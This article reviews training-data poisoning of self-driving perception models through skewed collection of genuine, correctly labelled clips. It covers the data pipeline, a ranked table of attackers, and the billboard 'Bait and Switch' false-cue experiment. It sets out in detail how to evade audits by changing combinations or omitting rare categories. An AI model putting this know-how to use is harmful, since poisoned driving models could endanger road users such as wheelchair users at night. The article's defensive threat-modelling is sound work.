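# Training data poisoning through skewed collection of driving data: threat models and detection

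## How driving data becomes learned behaviour

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance depend on a perception system, which is software that turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a constantly updated list of nearby vehicles, people, signs and lane markings. Engineers teach the system to recognise pedestrians by training a neural network on driving recordings with labelled pedestrians, rather than by writing rules. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the labels, so what the network can do depends heavily on what the recordings contained.

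Data poisoning is any manipulation of training data meant to change how the trained model behaves. Skewed collection is an inconspicuous form in which the attacker leaves every recording genuine and every label correct, and changes only which objects and events enter the dataset, how often they appear, or in what combination. Few researchers have studied exactly this attack on driving data, but carmakers and engineers have described how driving datasets are made. Following the data through that process is the easiest way to find where an attacker could skew it.

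### The data flywheel

Companies gather driving data in a repeating cycle, known in the industry as a data engine or data flywheel. They collect data, select and label some of it, train a model, send the new model out to the cars, and use what goes wrong there to decide what to collect next. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages as engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm see them, in a framework that follows ISO/PAS 8800, a safety standard for AI in road vehicles.

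The cycle begins with written requirements for the data. Some set label counts, such as a minimum number of distinct traffic lights or signs. Others specify which countries, weather, times of day and types of road, such as city streets or motorways, to include. Together they should cover the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the system has to work. If the requirements omit a category, checking the data against them will not show that it is missing.

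Route planning turns the requirements into trips. Abbaspour and colleagues treat it as a series of decisions aimed at jointly covering as many of the required conditions as possible in the fewest kilometres.

The cars record far more data than anyone can keep. In an October 2025 talk, transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said the fleet generates more driving data than Tesla could ever store. The trade publication Teslarati puts the amount at 500 years of driving every day. Tesla therefore filters the data. Elluswamy mentioned explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and a running comparison between what the model predicted and what then happened. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends triggers such as emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters.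 *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes a shift from recording everything and sorting it afterwards to choosing what to record based on what the dataset currently contains.

Selection can discard most of the labelled data. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a simulated-driving challenge, starts with about 10,000 labelled clips from an NVIDIA dataset of roughly 300,000 and keeps 1,400 after four rounds of selection. One of the selection methods compared scenes using a network trained on only about 1,000 clips. Nothing suggests that anything went wrong in this case, but anyone able to alter that network or the list of scenarios to look for could have changed which 14% of the labelled clips remained, without altering any recordings.

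Software now does most of the labelling, and people check it. In *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of difficult driving situations, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in both images and text) scores stretches of fleet recordings for scenario type and difficulty, and people verify the results. The labels are produced in the same way. Abbaspour and colleagues add an automated check for errors in the automatic labels. All of this checking tests only whether the label matches the image.

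Engineers then split the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final measurement. They usually stratify the split, so that each set has the same proportions of labels and conditions. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) does this with footage recorded in 28 countries and bought from an outside supplier, NATIX. It uses 85% for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing, with the same mix of countries in each. This is sound engineering, but it also passes any skew in the footage into the test set in equal measure. When a test set resembles the training data too closely, the model appears to perform better than it would on new data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite evidence of this from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets in which the cars revisit the same places across training and test sets. When researchers separated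 the places, the measured performance of mapping models fell significantly.

After training and testing, the company sends the model to the cars, and the cycle starts again. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that Rivian, an American carmaker, collects sensor data from customers' own vehicles and sends the new model to them over the air. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi, describes the cycle most explicitly. Driving failures determine which cases to select. Software and human experts annotate those cases, the corrections join the existing dataset, and the next model trains on them and a sample of the older data.

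A loop like this can repair a gap in the data or preserve it, depending on what flags failures. If cars handle some kind of road user badly and the failure is flagged, the next round will collect more examples. At Waymo, the robotaxi company, an AI evaluator called the Critic flags failures. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from one underlying model. A category missing from that model's training data could therefore weaken both the driving software and the Critic. This is an inference from the architecture, and nobody has published a test of it. Feedback from riders and communities does not share this weakness, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists it among the things that start a correction.

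These are companies' descriptions of their own systems. The comparison in *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) shows that the industrial data engines are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how closely daily practice follows the descriptions.

### Scale, and a fictional fleet

Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and more than 200 million by August 2026. They add millions of miles a week, and the flywheel processes exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Tesla owners had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres with driver assistance by November 2026, according to *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026), a notice on the Chinese motoring site 新浪汽车. Only a small part of that distance can have become training data.

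Numbers this large make poor worked examples, so this section uses a smaller, fictional fleet of 250 cars. Each car contributes 400 clips, which makes 100,000 clips in total, a third of the size of the NVIDIA dataset. Of these, 200 clips (0.2%) show a rare and safety-critical category, wheelchair users crossing the road at night, an average of less than one clip per car.

A clip is a short recording of fixed length, such as 20 seconds in *nuReasoning*. It is a better unit than a single video frame because neighbouring frames show almost the same thing. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cuts driving logs into ten-second clips for this reason, in line with common industry practice. Clips are still not fully independent of one another, since the 32,539 clips in that work come from only about 1,250 driving sessions.

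The link from these counts to behaviour is simple in its plainest form. Training minimises the average error over all clips. Sort the clips into groups, with n clips in a given group and N clips in all, and the quantity that training minimises is

overall error = sum over all groups of (n / N) × (average error within the group)

A group's share of the dataset is also its weight in training. Wheelchair users at night have a weight of 0.002. A network that failed on all 200 of those clips and succeeded on 98% of the rest would have an overall success rate of 97.8%. Removing the 200 clips removes their term from the sum, so nothing in training rewards or penalises any particular behaviour towards wheelchair users at night. The network's behaviour towards them then depends on what carries over from related groups, such as wheelchair users by day. Engineers often give rare groups extra weight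 to compensate, which helps when a group has few clips but not when it has none.

### Poisoning with true recordings

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, is the usual reference for the vocabulary of such attacks. As *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) summarises it, poisoning is an attack at training time that corrupts the learned model through manipulated data. Poisoning can be indiscriminate, lowering overall accuracy, or targeted. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning among eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision.

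A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The model otherwise performs normally, so ordinary accuracy figures look good. The triggers catalogued in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) are mostly things an attacker adds to the data, such as faint patterns in an image or particular words in a text. In clean-label poisoning, every training example carries its correct label. Adversa AI, a security company, describes it in *NIST AI 100-2 E2025 Adversarial Machine Learning* as subtle corruption of the data that is harder to detect because it leaves the labels alone. In skewed collection, the attacker leaves the images alone as well. The attacker might be a driver, a contractor or someone with access to the selection rules, and has three ways to proceed.

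Skewed collection can change how often a category appears in the dataset. In the fictional fleet, 150 of the 200 clips of wheelchair users at night never reach the dataset. A search for the category still returns 50 correct examples, but its weight in training has fallen from 0.2% to about 0.05%. With an 85/5/10 split, about five of the remaining clips land in the test set, where one chance hit or miss moves the score by 20 percentage points.

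Another is to change a combination while every total stays put. Suppose that 30,000 of the fleet's clips show night driving and 20,000 contain pedestrians, and that in honest data pedestrians are equally common by day and by night. An attacker then swaps clips so that pedestrians appear almost only in daylight:

| Clips | Honest collection | Changed combination |
|---|---|---|
| Night, with pedestrians | 6,000 | 600 |
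| Night, without pedestrians | 24,000 | 29,400 |
| Day, with pedestrians | 14,000 | 19,400 |
| Day, without pedestrians | 56,000 | 50,600 |

Both columns contain 30,000 night clips and 20,000 pedestrian clips. In the honest data, 20% of night clips contain a pedestrian, the same share as day clips, so darkness does not help predict whether one is present. In the altered data, the share is 2% at night and nearly 28% by day. A network trained on the altered data makes fewer training errors if it treats darkness as evidence against pedestrians than if it ignores darkness. Whether a real network would take that shortcut has to be tested by experiment, but the industry is familiar with the danger. Elluswamy said that Tesla's network takes in around two billion tokens (units of data) for 30 seconds of driving and outputs roughly two, and warned about spurious correlations between input and output.

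The last is omission, which leaves a category missing. If the attacker leaves out all 200 clips of wheelchair users at night, the dataset shrinks from 100,000 clips to 99,800, unless the attacker replaces them with 200 ordinary clips. The test set is drawn from the same pool, so it contains no wheelchair users at night either, and testing cannot reveal a failure to handle them.

### Why inspecting single clips finds nothing

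A check that passes or fails each clip by looking only at that clip and its labels cannot detect skew in a dataset of genuine, correctly labelled clips. If the check works properly, it passes every such clip, whether the dataset has 200 clips of wheelchair users at night, 50, or none. Making the check stricter or hiring better annotators does not help, because the skew is a property of the dataset as a whole.

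Many standard defences against poisoning work sample by sample. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several from supervised learning. Reject On Negative Impact removes training samples that lower a classifier's accuracy. It can't correct omission, because there is nothing to remove. Its effect on surplus clips depends on the data used to measure accuracy, and if those data share the skew, the surplus clips may even appear to help. Outlier tests compare each clip with the others and discard those that lie far from the rest. This can make skewed collection worse. If an attacker cuts the number of clips of wheelchair users from 200 to 50, the remaining clips look more unusual, and a strict filter might remove them too. A third approach, guiding training with a small set of trusted data, is more promising if the trusted set contains the affected category. A random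 sample of 1,000 clips from honest data would contain two clips of wheelchair users at night on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none.

### Accident and intent

Driving data is skewed even without an attack. *From Big Data to Fast Data* describes common scenes as massively over-represented and safety-critical ones as sparse, and Elluswamy said that a random sample from Tesla's fleet would be mostly dull highway driving. Abbaspour and colleagues give a lack of night-time scenes, in a system meant to operate at night, as a textbook case of an incomplete dataset. Engineers also skew datasets deliberately, and rightly, when they select for rare events. A mismatch between a dataset and real driving is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

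Whether 150 clips are missing because the cars were usually parked by nine in the evening or because a contractor deleted them, the same 50 clips remain, and training on them gives the same result. Deliberate skew differs from ordinary sampling bias in its intent and in the attacker's ability to respond to checks. An accidental gap doesn't change in response to checks, so a manager who counts the night clips, sees too few and orders more night driving will probably close it. An attacker who knows that the manager counts night clips will supply the full 30,000 and leave out the pedestrians, as in the table above. If the manager starts counting pairs of conditions, the attacker can move to triples, such as pedestrians at night in rain. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and rarer combinations have fewer untampered clips for comparison.

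## Building the threat model: who can skew the data, and at which stage

No fixed list of checks will stop an attacker who adapts to them, so the defender first needs a threat model, a written account of who might attack and what they can reach. The defender builds it by listing every point where data enters or drops out of the dataset, then recording each possible attacker's access, knowledge, goal, budget and need for stealth.

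### Where data enters and where it drops out

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, sort attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they strike: data, training or inference (when the finished model is running). Skewed collection falls entirely within the data stage, so the defender has to divide that stage more finely. For the fictional fleet of 250 cars, the list might look like this:

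| Stage | What someone could add | What someone could drop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | Objects and scenes that passing cars record | Little, short of closing a road | Anyone |
| Driving | Trips at chosen places and hours | Trips that nobody makes | Drivers, owners, contractors |
| Recording | Events that match a trigger | Events that match none | Engineers who write the triggers |
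| Delivery | Extra clips | Clips deleted before upload | Owners, contractors |
| Outside data | Batches from suppliers or public datasets | Categories the supplier left out | Suppliers, contributors |
| Selection | More of a favoured category | Clips below a score or over a quota | Engineers who set the rules |
| Labelling | Nothing | Clips marked as unusable | Annotators |

The column for dropped data is the easier one to neglect. Gupta and Passerone name deletion alongside injection and alteration as ways to poison a dataset, but the three leave very different traces. Someone can later examine a clip that was added to the dataset, but not a trip that nobody made. The defender should therefore note beside each row whether the company keeps any record of what it discards. If it keeps none, an auditor can only infer a loss from the data that remains.

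### Five questions about each attacker

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies lidar recordings to a carmaker, either as the owner of a self-driving car or through a public dataset. The attacker has no access to the training process or to anyone else's recordings, but can make small changes to the road scene, such as parking a car or setting down an object. The attacker also knows the model's architecture, perhaps from an open-source driving platform or an employee. The attacker wants the victim's car to fail to detect the vehicle in front whenever a particular object is present, which could cause a rear-end collision. The model has to work normally at all other times so that the attack goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud and unfair competition as motives.

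On a public driving dataset, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean data fell by less than 10%. It also worked on a physical lidar testbed. The attacker inserted points into the recordings and altered the labels instead of skewing what was collected, but most of the threat model still applies to skewed collection.

Skewing changes which knowledge is useful to an attacker. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who contributes correctly labelled samples to public datasets and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training settings. Not knowing these would hardly hinder someone who skews the data, since skewing does not involve computing a distortion to suit a particular network. That attacker gains more from knowing how many clips of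 each kind the company already has and which of those counts anyone checks.

Five types of attacker cover most of the stages in the table.

**An outsider who alters the roadside** needs no account or contract. They can place something, such as a billboard, where fleet cars will record it, but they can hardly keep anything out of the dataset. They also cannot see whether the cars saved the clips or whether the selection rules kept them.

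**A driver or owner in the fleet** is what *FedWM-Guard* (2026) calls "authenticated but behaviorally untrusted". The company can verify that the recordings come from a genuine car, but not what the driver intends. *FedWM-Guard* deals with federated learning, in which cars train on their own data and send in changes to the model instead of recordings, but the description fits ordinary collection just as well. Drivers choose their streets and hours, so they can avoid driving after dark without having to explain why.

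**A collection contractor** sets routes and shifts for many cars and handles the recordings before delivery. The contract includes the customer's data requirements, so the contractor has a good idea of what the customer will count. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study of national security risks, notes that state-aligned contractors combine technical expertise with legitimate commercial cover. A contractor might also skew the data for ordinary business reasons, such as the cost of night shifts.

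**A contributor to a public dataset** can download all of it and so knows its contents as well as the victim does. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), which studies systems that learn by imitating demonstrations, argues that an attacker needs only minimal editing access, and that such access is becoming easier to get as large datasets become public. Poisoning can also be cheap. Hershkovitz recounts that in 2023 researchers working with web data showed that about $60 would buy enough expired domains to poison 0.01% of a dataset. This method works on datasets that are lists of links, but the makers of driving datasets usually host the recordings themselves.

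**An insider who sets routes or selection rules** needs no recordings, because changing one threshold affects all 100,000 clips. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a rival, a criminal group or a state to plant subtle, long-lived faults. Someone who breaks into the company's cloud storage with an engineer's password also belongs in this category.

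A lawsuit in China illustrates the first kind of insider, though it concerns code rather than driving data and rests on allegations. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance accused a former doctoral intern of tampering with a model training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern that August and says the interference did not affect its official projects. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes a claim of this size against an intern as unusual.

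### The formal statement

Gupta and Passerone put the attacker's problem into symbols. Let D be the clean training set, Δ (delta) the set of samples the attacker injects, alters or mislabels, and ε (epsilon) the budget. The attacker builds a new training set

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

and chooses Δ to make the trained model's loss (its error) as large as possible on some target. The target can be the whole range of inputs or one particular subset. D′ must also stay statistically close enough to D to pass the defender's data checks.

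The union sign ∪ only ever adds samples to D, so the formula leaves out deletion, although the survey's text includes it. Skewed collection needs both. If R is the set of clips that the attacker removes or prevents, and A the set that the attacker adds, then

D′ = (D without R) ∪ A

where every clip in A is a genuine recording with a correct label.

Some forms of the attack require replacing far more clips than others. Removing every clip of wheelchair users at night means replacing 200 clips with ordinary ones. Changing how often darkness and pedestrians occur together, as in the earlier table, means replacing 5,400 night clips that contain pedestrians and 5,400 day clips that don't, or 54 times as many clips in total. A weaker association would require fewer replacements, but an attacker who wants to link two common features of driving generally has to replace much more data than one who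 targets a rare feature.

The closeness condition also needs adjusting, because the defender never sees D. If the attack began with the first recording, no clean version ever existed. In practice, the defender compares D′ with a reference distribution, the frequencies and combinations an auditor expects, so the attacker has to keep each number the auditor checks within its tolerance.

### Why a budget in clips misleads

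Papers on poisoning attacks usually express how much data the attacker can poison as a number or share of samples. Lazrag and colleagues test rates from 0% to 40%, on general 3D models of objects rather than road scenes. In the fictional fleet, 40% would be everything that 100 cars recorded, far more than any single driver could supply. But a small percentage is not necessarily safe. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model. Those files are text, and nobody has established a comparable figure for genuine driving clips.

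A bigger problem with measuring an attacker's budget in samples is that the same number of clips can take very different amounts of effort. At 20 seconds each, 400 clips amount to two hours and 13 minutes of recording, which one person could do in an evening on one street. Collecting 400 clips from 400 streets on different nights would take a coordinated group or one very persistent person.

The defender should therefore count sources, places and time as well. Hivemapper, a network that pays drivers to map roads with dashcams, does something similar. According to its *Map Data Structure and Verification*, the network accepts a road sign or traffic light once several independent devices have reported it at the same location in the same period. It gives more weight to devices with different hardware identities, routes that don't overlap and observations made at separate times. Two devices in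 the same car count as one, and a new device starts with low trust.

Cross-checking observations from different devices makes it harder to invent a road sign. It does much less against skewed collection, because it confirms that objects exist, and the objects in skewed data are real. Hivemapper's *Why is location verification important?* argues that contributors can't game its rewards because they have to drive real roads to earn them, but an attacker can skew the data while driving real roads. Cross-checking also works better for fixed objects. The next car can confirm a traffic light, but often only one car sees a wheelchair user cross. Even for fixed objects, Hivemapper concedes that quiet areas may have too few devices to reach agreement.

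Counting sources across the whole fleet can also mislead. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), another work on federated learning, protects a shared model by discarding updates that stray too far from those of the honest majority, but acknowledges that this can fail once an attacker controls more than a certain fraction of the fleet. For a rare category, the relevant majority is that of the cars that record it, which are a small part of the fleet. Suppose a contractor runs 25 of the 250 cars and records 10% of all clips. Its cars work night shifts in the city centre and record 150 of the 200 clips of wheelchair users at night, while 15 other cars record the remaining 50. The contractor then has 10% of the fleet, but 25 of the 40 cars that record the category and three quarters of the clips of it.

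An attacker can disguise malicious changes as normal variation over time. In the attack that *FedWM-Guard* describes, updates from honest cars sometimes arrive late and differ from the current model. Filters have to tolerate these differences, so the attacker times malicious updates to fall within that tolerance. Seasonal variation probably creates a similar opening in driving data. If honest night clips contain fewer pedestrians in January than in June, removing a few more in January will attract less attention.

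### Three goals

The attacker's goal determines which of these budgets matters most. An attacker may want the model to perform worse overall, to fail on a subgroup such as wheelchair users at night, or to fail when a particular cue is present. Gupta and Passerone draw similar distinctions and note that general degradation typically requires broader access to the data than a targeted attack does.

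General degradation of the model is the easiest effect of poisoning to catch. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) considers it unlikely that a company would put a visibly degraded model into production. It regards backdoors as the more serious weakness, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can easily overlook them.

Failure on a small subgroup is nearly as hard to notice as a backdoor. Any member of the subgroup can trigger it, so the attacker doesn't have to be present but also can't choose the victim or the moment. Subgroup failure is therefore a poor tool for insurance fraud, but it works well for damaging a competitor's reputation.

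If a model fails in response to a cue, the attacker can use the cue to control when it fails. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* explains that a model trained on the poisoned data is likely to associate the trigger with the action the attacker wants. In skewed collection, the cue has to be something that occurs on the road or that someone can put there. A rare object takes less effort to use as a cue than darkness, for the reason the 10,800 clips illustrate, and an attacker can bring it along when needed.

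An attack can also combine these goals. One of the two attacks in *FedWM-Guard* uses no trigger. It leaves short-range predictions looking normal, but errors build up over longer predictions in safety-critical scenes, so a defender who measures only short-range accuracy would miss it.

### The incident record

Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident against autonomous vehicles from either the media or research. All but one of the published attacks they list involved no vehicle, and the exception used a small test vehicle.

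No confirmed case seems to have become public since. Upstream (2026), a vehicle security company, analysed 494 publicly reported cyber incidents in the car and mobility industry in 2025. Ransom was involved in 44% of them, and 67% came through cloud systems and telematics, the equipment that connects cars to company servers. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026), an account of Upstream's annual report, puts the total since 2010 at 2,371 and describes training data poisoning as a risk but mentions no cases. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning from other fields: a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to produce racist posts, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and two research demonstrations, one of attacks on Wikipedia and web image datasets and one of corrupted data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

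How reassuring this is depends on how often people would notice an attack and report it. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because the attacker demands payment. Even so, ThaiCERT's *As Vehicles Become Computers, Researchers Warn Ransomware Is Targeting Not Only Automakers* (2026) describes the 494 incidents as probably a small fraction of the true number. A skewed dataset is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary gap in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public. The probability that ten attacks would all go unreported would then be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and it would take 59 attacks for the chance of at least one report to reach 95%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, five attacks would be enough to reach that 95% chance.

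So the clean record is decent evidence that carmakers are not suffering dozens of crude, conspicuous poisonings, but it is very weak evidence about whether a few subtle ones have happened. It doesn't show that they have, and treating a lack of reports as proof of a hidden attacker makes the claim impossible to disprove. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that, in practice, threat models remain unrealistic because there are so few incidents to learn from, and that an attacker whose work nobody can detect faces no penalty.

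### Why would anyone bother?

There is a good case that nobody would poison a car's training data, because attacking its sensors is easier. Gupta and Passerone find that data poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline, while an attack on a deployed car's sensors may need only a printed sign, a patch or a light. They judge sensor inputs to be the most exposed part of a vehicle's vision system. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a pattern of black and white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. Someone who wants one car to crash can print such a pattern in a few hours, whereas poisoning the car's training data would take months. Even then, the selection rules might discard the poisoned clips, or the next round of collection might dilute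 them.

But poisoning can reach more cars than stripes can. Stripes affect only the cars that pass them, and someone can find and remove them. A poisoned dataset shapes a model that the company then sends to every car. Gupta and Passerone similarly note that a compromised model component can be reused across many vehicles, though they add that an attacker can also copy cheap physical props from place to place. Large targets appeal to attackers. By Upstream's count, 61% of the incidents in 2025 had the potential to affect thousands to millions of vehicles or other mobility assets.

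Whether poisoning is a plausible choice depends on the attacker. For an insurance fraudster or a vandal, attacking the sensors is faster, cheaper and more reliable, so neither seems to have much reason to spend months poisoning a dataset. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to cause widespread or deniable harm and already has access through their job. Contractors get such access when they are hired, so it is a lower barrier than it sounds. Because sensor attacks are cheap, outsiders and lone drivers can rank low as poisoning threats, but this is a much weaker reason to ignore contractors and insiders.

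### Ranking the attackers

The table below ranks the attackers for the fictional fleet, first by how much of a rare, safety-critical category they could change, then by cost and risk of exposure. It uses the contractor with 25 cars and assumes that the company may add 5,000 clips from a public dataset. The ranking is a judgement, since no incident data exist to test it, and it should change with the fleet. For example, the contractor would rank lower if the company split the night shifts among several unrelated contractors, and the third row would disappear if the company added no public data.

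| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Likeliest goal | Need for stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insider who sets routes or selection rules | Rules that govern every clip | Current counts and planned checks | All 100,000 clips and 250 cars, at the cost of one edit | Failure on a subgroup | High: colleagues can review the change |
| 2. Collection contractor | Routes, shifts and undelivered recordings | The customer's data requirements | 10,000 clips from 25 cars over months, including 150 of the 200 rare ones | Failure on a subgroup | Moderate: costs and staffing offer excuses |
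| 3. Contributor to a public dataset | Their own contributions | The whole public dataset, but not the company's | At most 5,000 clips, with sources, places and times that are hard to verify | Failure on a subgroup or a cue | High: anyone can inspect the data |
| 4. Driver or owner | One car | Little about the other cars' data | 400 clips from one source, mostly on familiar streets | Failure on a cue | Low: driving habits need no excuse |
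| 5. Outsider who alters the roadside | Public roads | Nothing about which clips survive | Clips from a few places, for as long as the object stands there | Failure on a cue | Moderate: the object is in public view |

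## Staged surroundings: teaching a model a false cue

In the published experiment closest to skewed collection, the attacker is an outsider who alters the roadside, the type that came last in that ranking. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, placed billboards beside traffic lights in a driving simulator and matched the picture on each billboard to the colour of its light. They did not alter the recordings or the labels. A classifier trained on those recordings depended partly on the billboards, and its accuracy collapsed when the pictures were swapped.

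A billboard like this is a false cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. Staging the surroundings changes which things appear together in the dataset, much as swapping pedestrian clips did in the fictional fleet.

### The billboard experiment

Patel and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network with about 11 million weights. They replaced the network's final layer so that it would classify traffic lights as green, red or yellow. They first trained it on 10,400 images of each colour from town A, which has 24 traffic lights. It reached 99.57% accuracy there but only 65.51% in town B, which has 37. This drop would give a company an ordinary reason to retrain the network on local data, and the attack depends on that retraining.

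In town B, the billboards showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The simulated car recorded 12,400 images for each light colour, all within 35 metres of a light and all correctly labelled. For the test, the attacker swapped the pictures so that the cat appeared at green, the fish at red and the dog at yellow.

The billboards did no harm by themselves. After retraining on clean data, the network scored 98.25% in town B on test images that included billboards. Accuracy fell only when the pictures had matched the lights during training:

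| Lights with matched billboards in training | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy with billboards at new locations | Accuracy with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | No new locations left | 35% |

Three billboards, at 8% of the town's lights, lowered accuracy at those lights by 21 percentage points. With nine billboards, the retrained network did slightly worse at those lights than the original network had in town B without any local training. The false cue also transferred to intersections that had no billboard during training, and the transfer was more complete when the attacker had used more lights. The paper's text describes the third column as new locations, but its figure describes it as all locations in the town. If the figure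 is right, accuracy at the new lights alone was up to about three points higher than the column shows, which would barely change the result.

The network's 33.89% accuracy is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common colours, but it more likely means that the network based some answers on the light and others on the billboard. A classifier that used only the permuted billboards would get every image wrong. If every answer followed either the light or the billboard, and the network never misread a light, then about a third of the answers followed the light. Patel and colleagues give only overall accuracy. A breakdown of the errors would settle the question, because every error caused by a billboard should match the colour that appeared with its picture in training.

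Companies often retrain only the last layers of a network, which is cheaper. When Patel and colleagues tested this, it weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 18 lights poisoned, retraining all the layers reduced accuracy at those lights to 62.4%. Accuracy was 65.7% when they retrained only the last two convolutional layers (which pick out visual patterns) and the linear layers, and 73.7% when they retrained only the last convolutional layer and the linear layers, about a fifth of the weights.

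An ordinary test would probably have missed this, because test images from the same town B recordings would have shown the same matched billboards. A distribution audit might find the pattern by counting which pictures appear with which colours, but only if someone had labelled the billboards.

The experiment shows that staging can work on a network trained in the usual way, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a production system. It used a simulator, a small network and a single task with three possible answers. All the retraining data came from one small town, whereas a fleet's data would include lights from many cities. A system that first locates the traffic light and then classifies a close crop of it would exclude most of a billboard. The attacker also has to be present twice, once to match the pictures to the lights during collection and again to permute them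 after deployment, knowing the state of each light in real time both times.

### Why the cue can outweigh the light

Some arithmetic explains why a network would use a billboard when a perfectly good traffic light is in view. Suppose that the network reads the light correctly 95% of the time, and that its errors divide equally between the other two colours. A reading of "green" is then 0.95 / 0.025 = 38 times as likely when the light is green as when it is red. Taking the natural logarithm of this ratio gives the log-evidence, which has the convenient property that evidence from separate observations adds up:

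evidence from the light = ln(0.95 / 0.025) = ln 38 = 3.64

Now suppose that the picture on the billboard agrees with the light 99% of the time in the training data, and that the mismatches again divide equally:

evidence from the billboard = ln(0.99 / 0.005) = ln 198 = 5.29

During training, the two nearly always support the same colour, and a network that uses both makes fewer errors than one that uses only the light. When the attacker shows the cat, which used to accompany red, beside a green light, the evidence divides:

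| | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the light | 3.64 | 0 | 0 |
| From the billboard | 0 | 5.29 | 0 |
| Total | 3.64 | 5.29 | 0 |

These totals convert back to probabilities of 84% for red and 16% for green. In general, the swapped cue outweighs the real cue whenever it matched the label in training more reliably than the network can read the real cue.

The addition is valid only if the two sources of error are independent once the colour is known. Often they won't be. Low sun or a parked lorry could hide both the light and the billboard, and adding the two figures would then overstate the total. The calculation also assumes that the three colours are equally common, as they were in the simulated data. A trained network may not weigh evidence in exactly this way, although the last layer of a ResNet18 does add up weighted features into one score per colour.

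In the experiment, the billboards agreed with the lights every time. Perfect agreement has infinite log-evidence, so an ideal statistician with no other knowledge would have trusted the billboards completely and scored 0%. The network probably did better because it had already learned to read traffic lights in town A, and because training stops after a finite number of steps. This would also explain why retraining fewer layers did less damage.

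The strength of a cue depends on how often it agrees with the label *when it is present*. Adding a million images without billboards therefore doesn't dilute the attack, because the agreement stays at 100%. Counterexamples do weaken the cue. If half of all appearances of the three pictures were unrelated to the light, agreement would fall to about 67% and the log-evidence to ln 4 = 1.39, well below the 3.64 from the light. Honestly collected driving data contains plenty of counterexamples for common features such as rain or parked cars, but none for a picture that only the attacker displays.

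The same arithmetic applies when nobody stages anything. In the fictional fleet, the swap changed the odds that a night clip contains a pedestrian from 1:4 to 1:49. Suppose a camera image taken at night favours "pedestrian" by 19 to 1, as a reading that is right 95% of the time would. Multiplying the odds (the same operation as adding logarithms) gives 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%, on the unaltered data and 19 to 49, or 28%, on the altered data. A network that had learned the false association would now rate an empty road as more likely, even though the pedestrian and the image are the same.

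### How few examples are enough

Neural networks can learn a false cue from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. They then counted how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by a set margin. In three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 small images, one to three training images with a strong pattern were enough for a clear effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Across all the networks trained on handwritten digits, for example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%.

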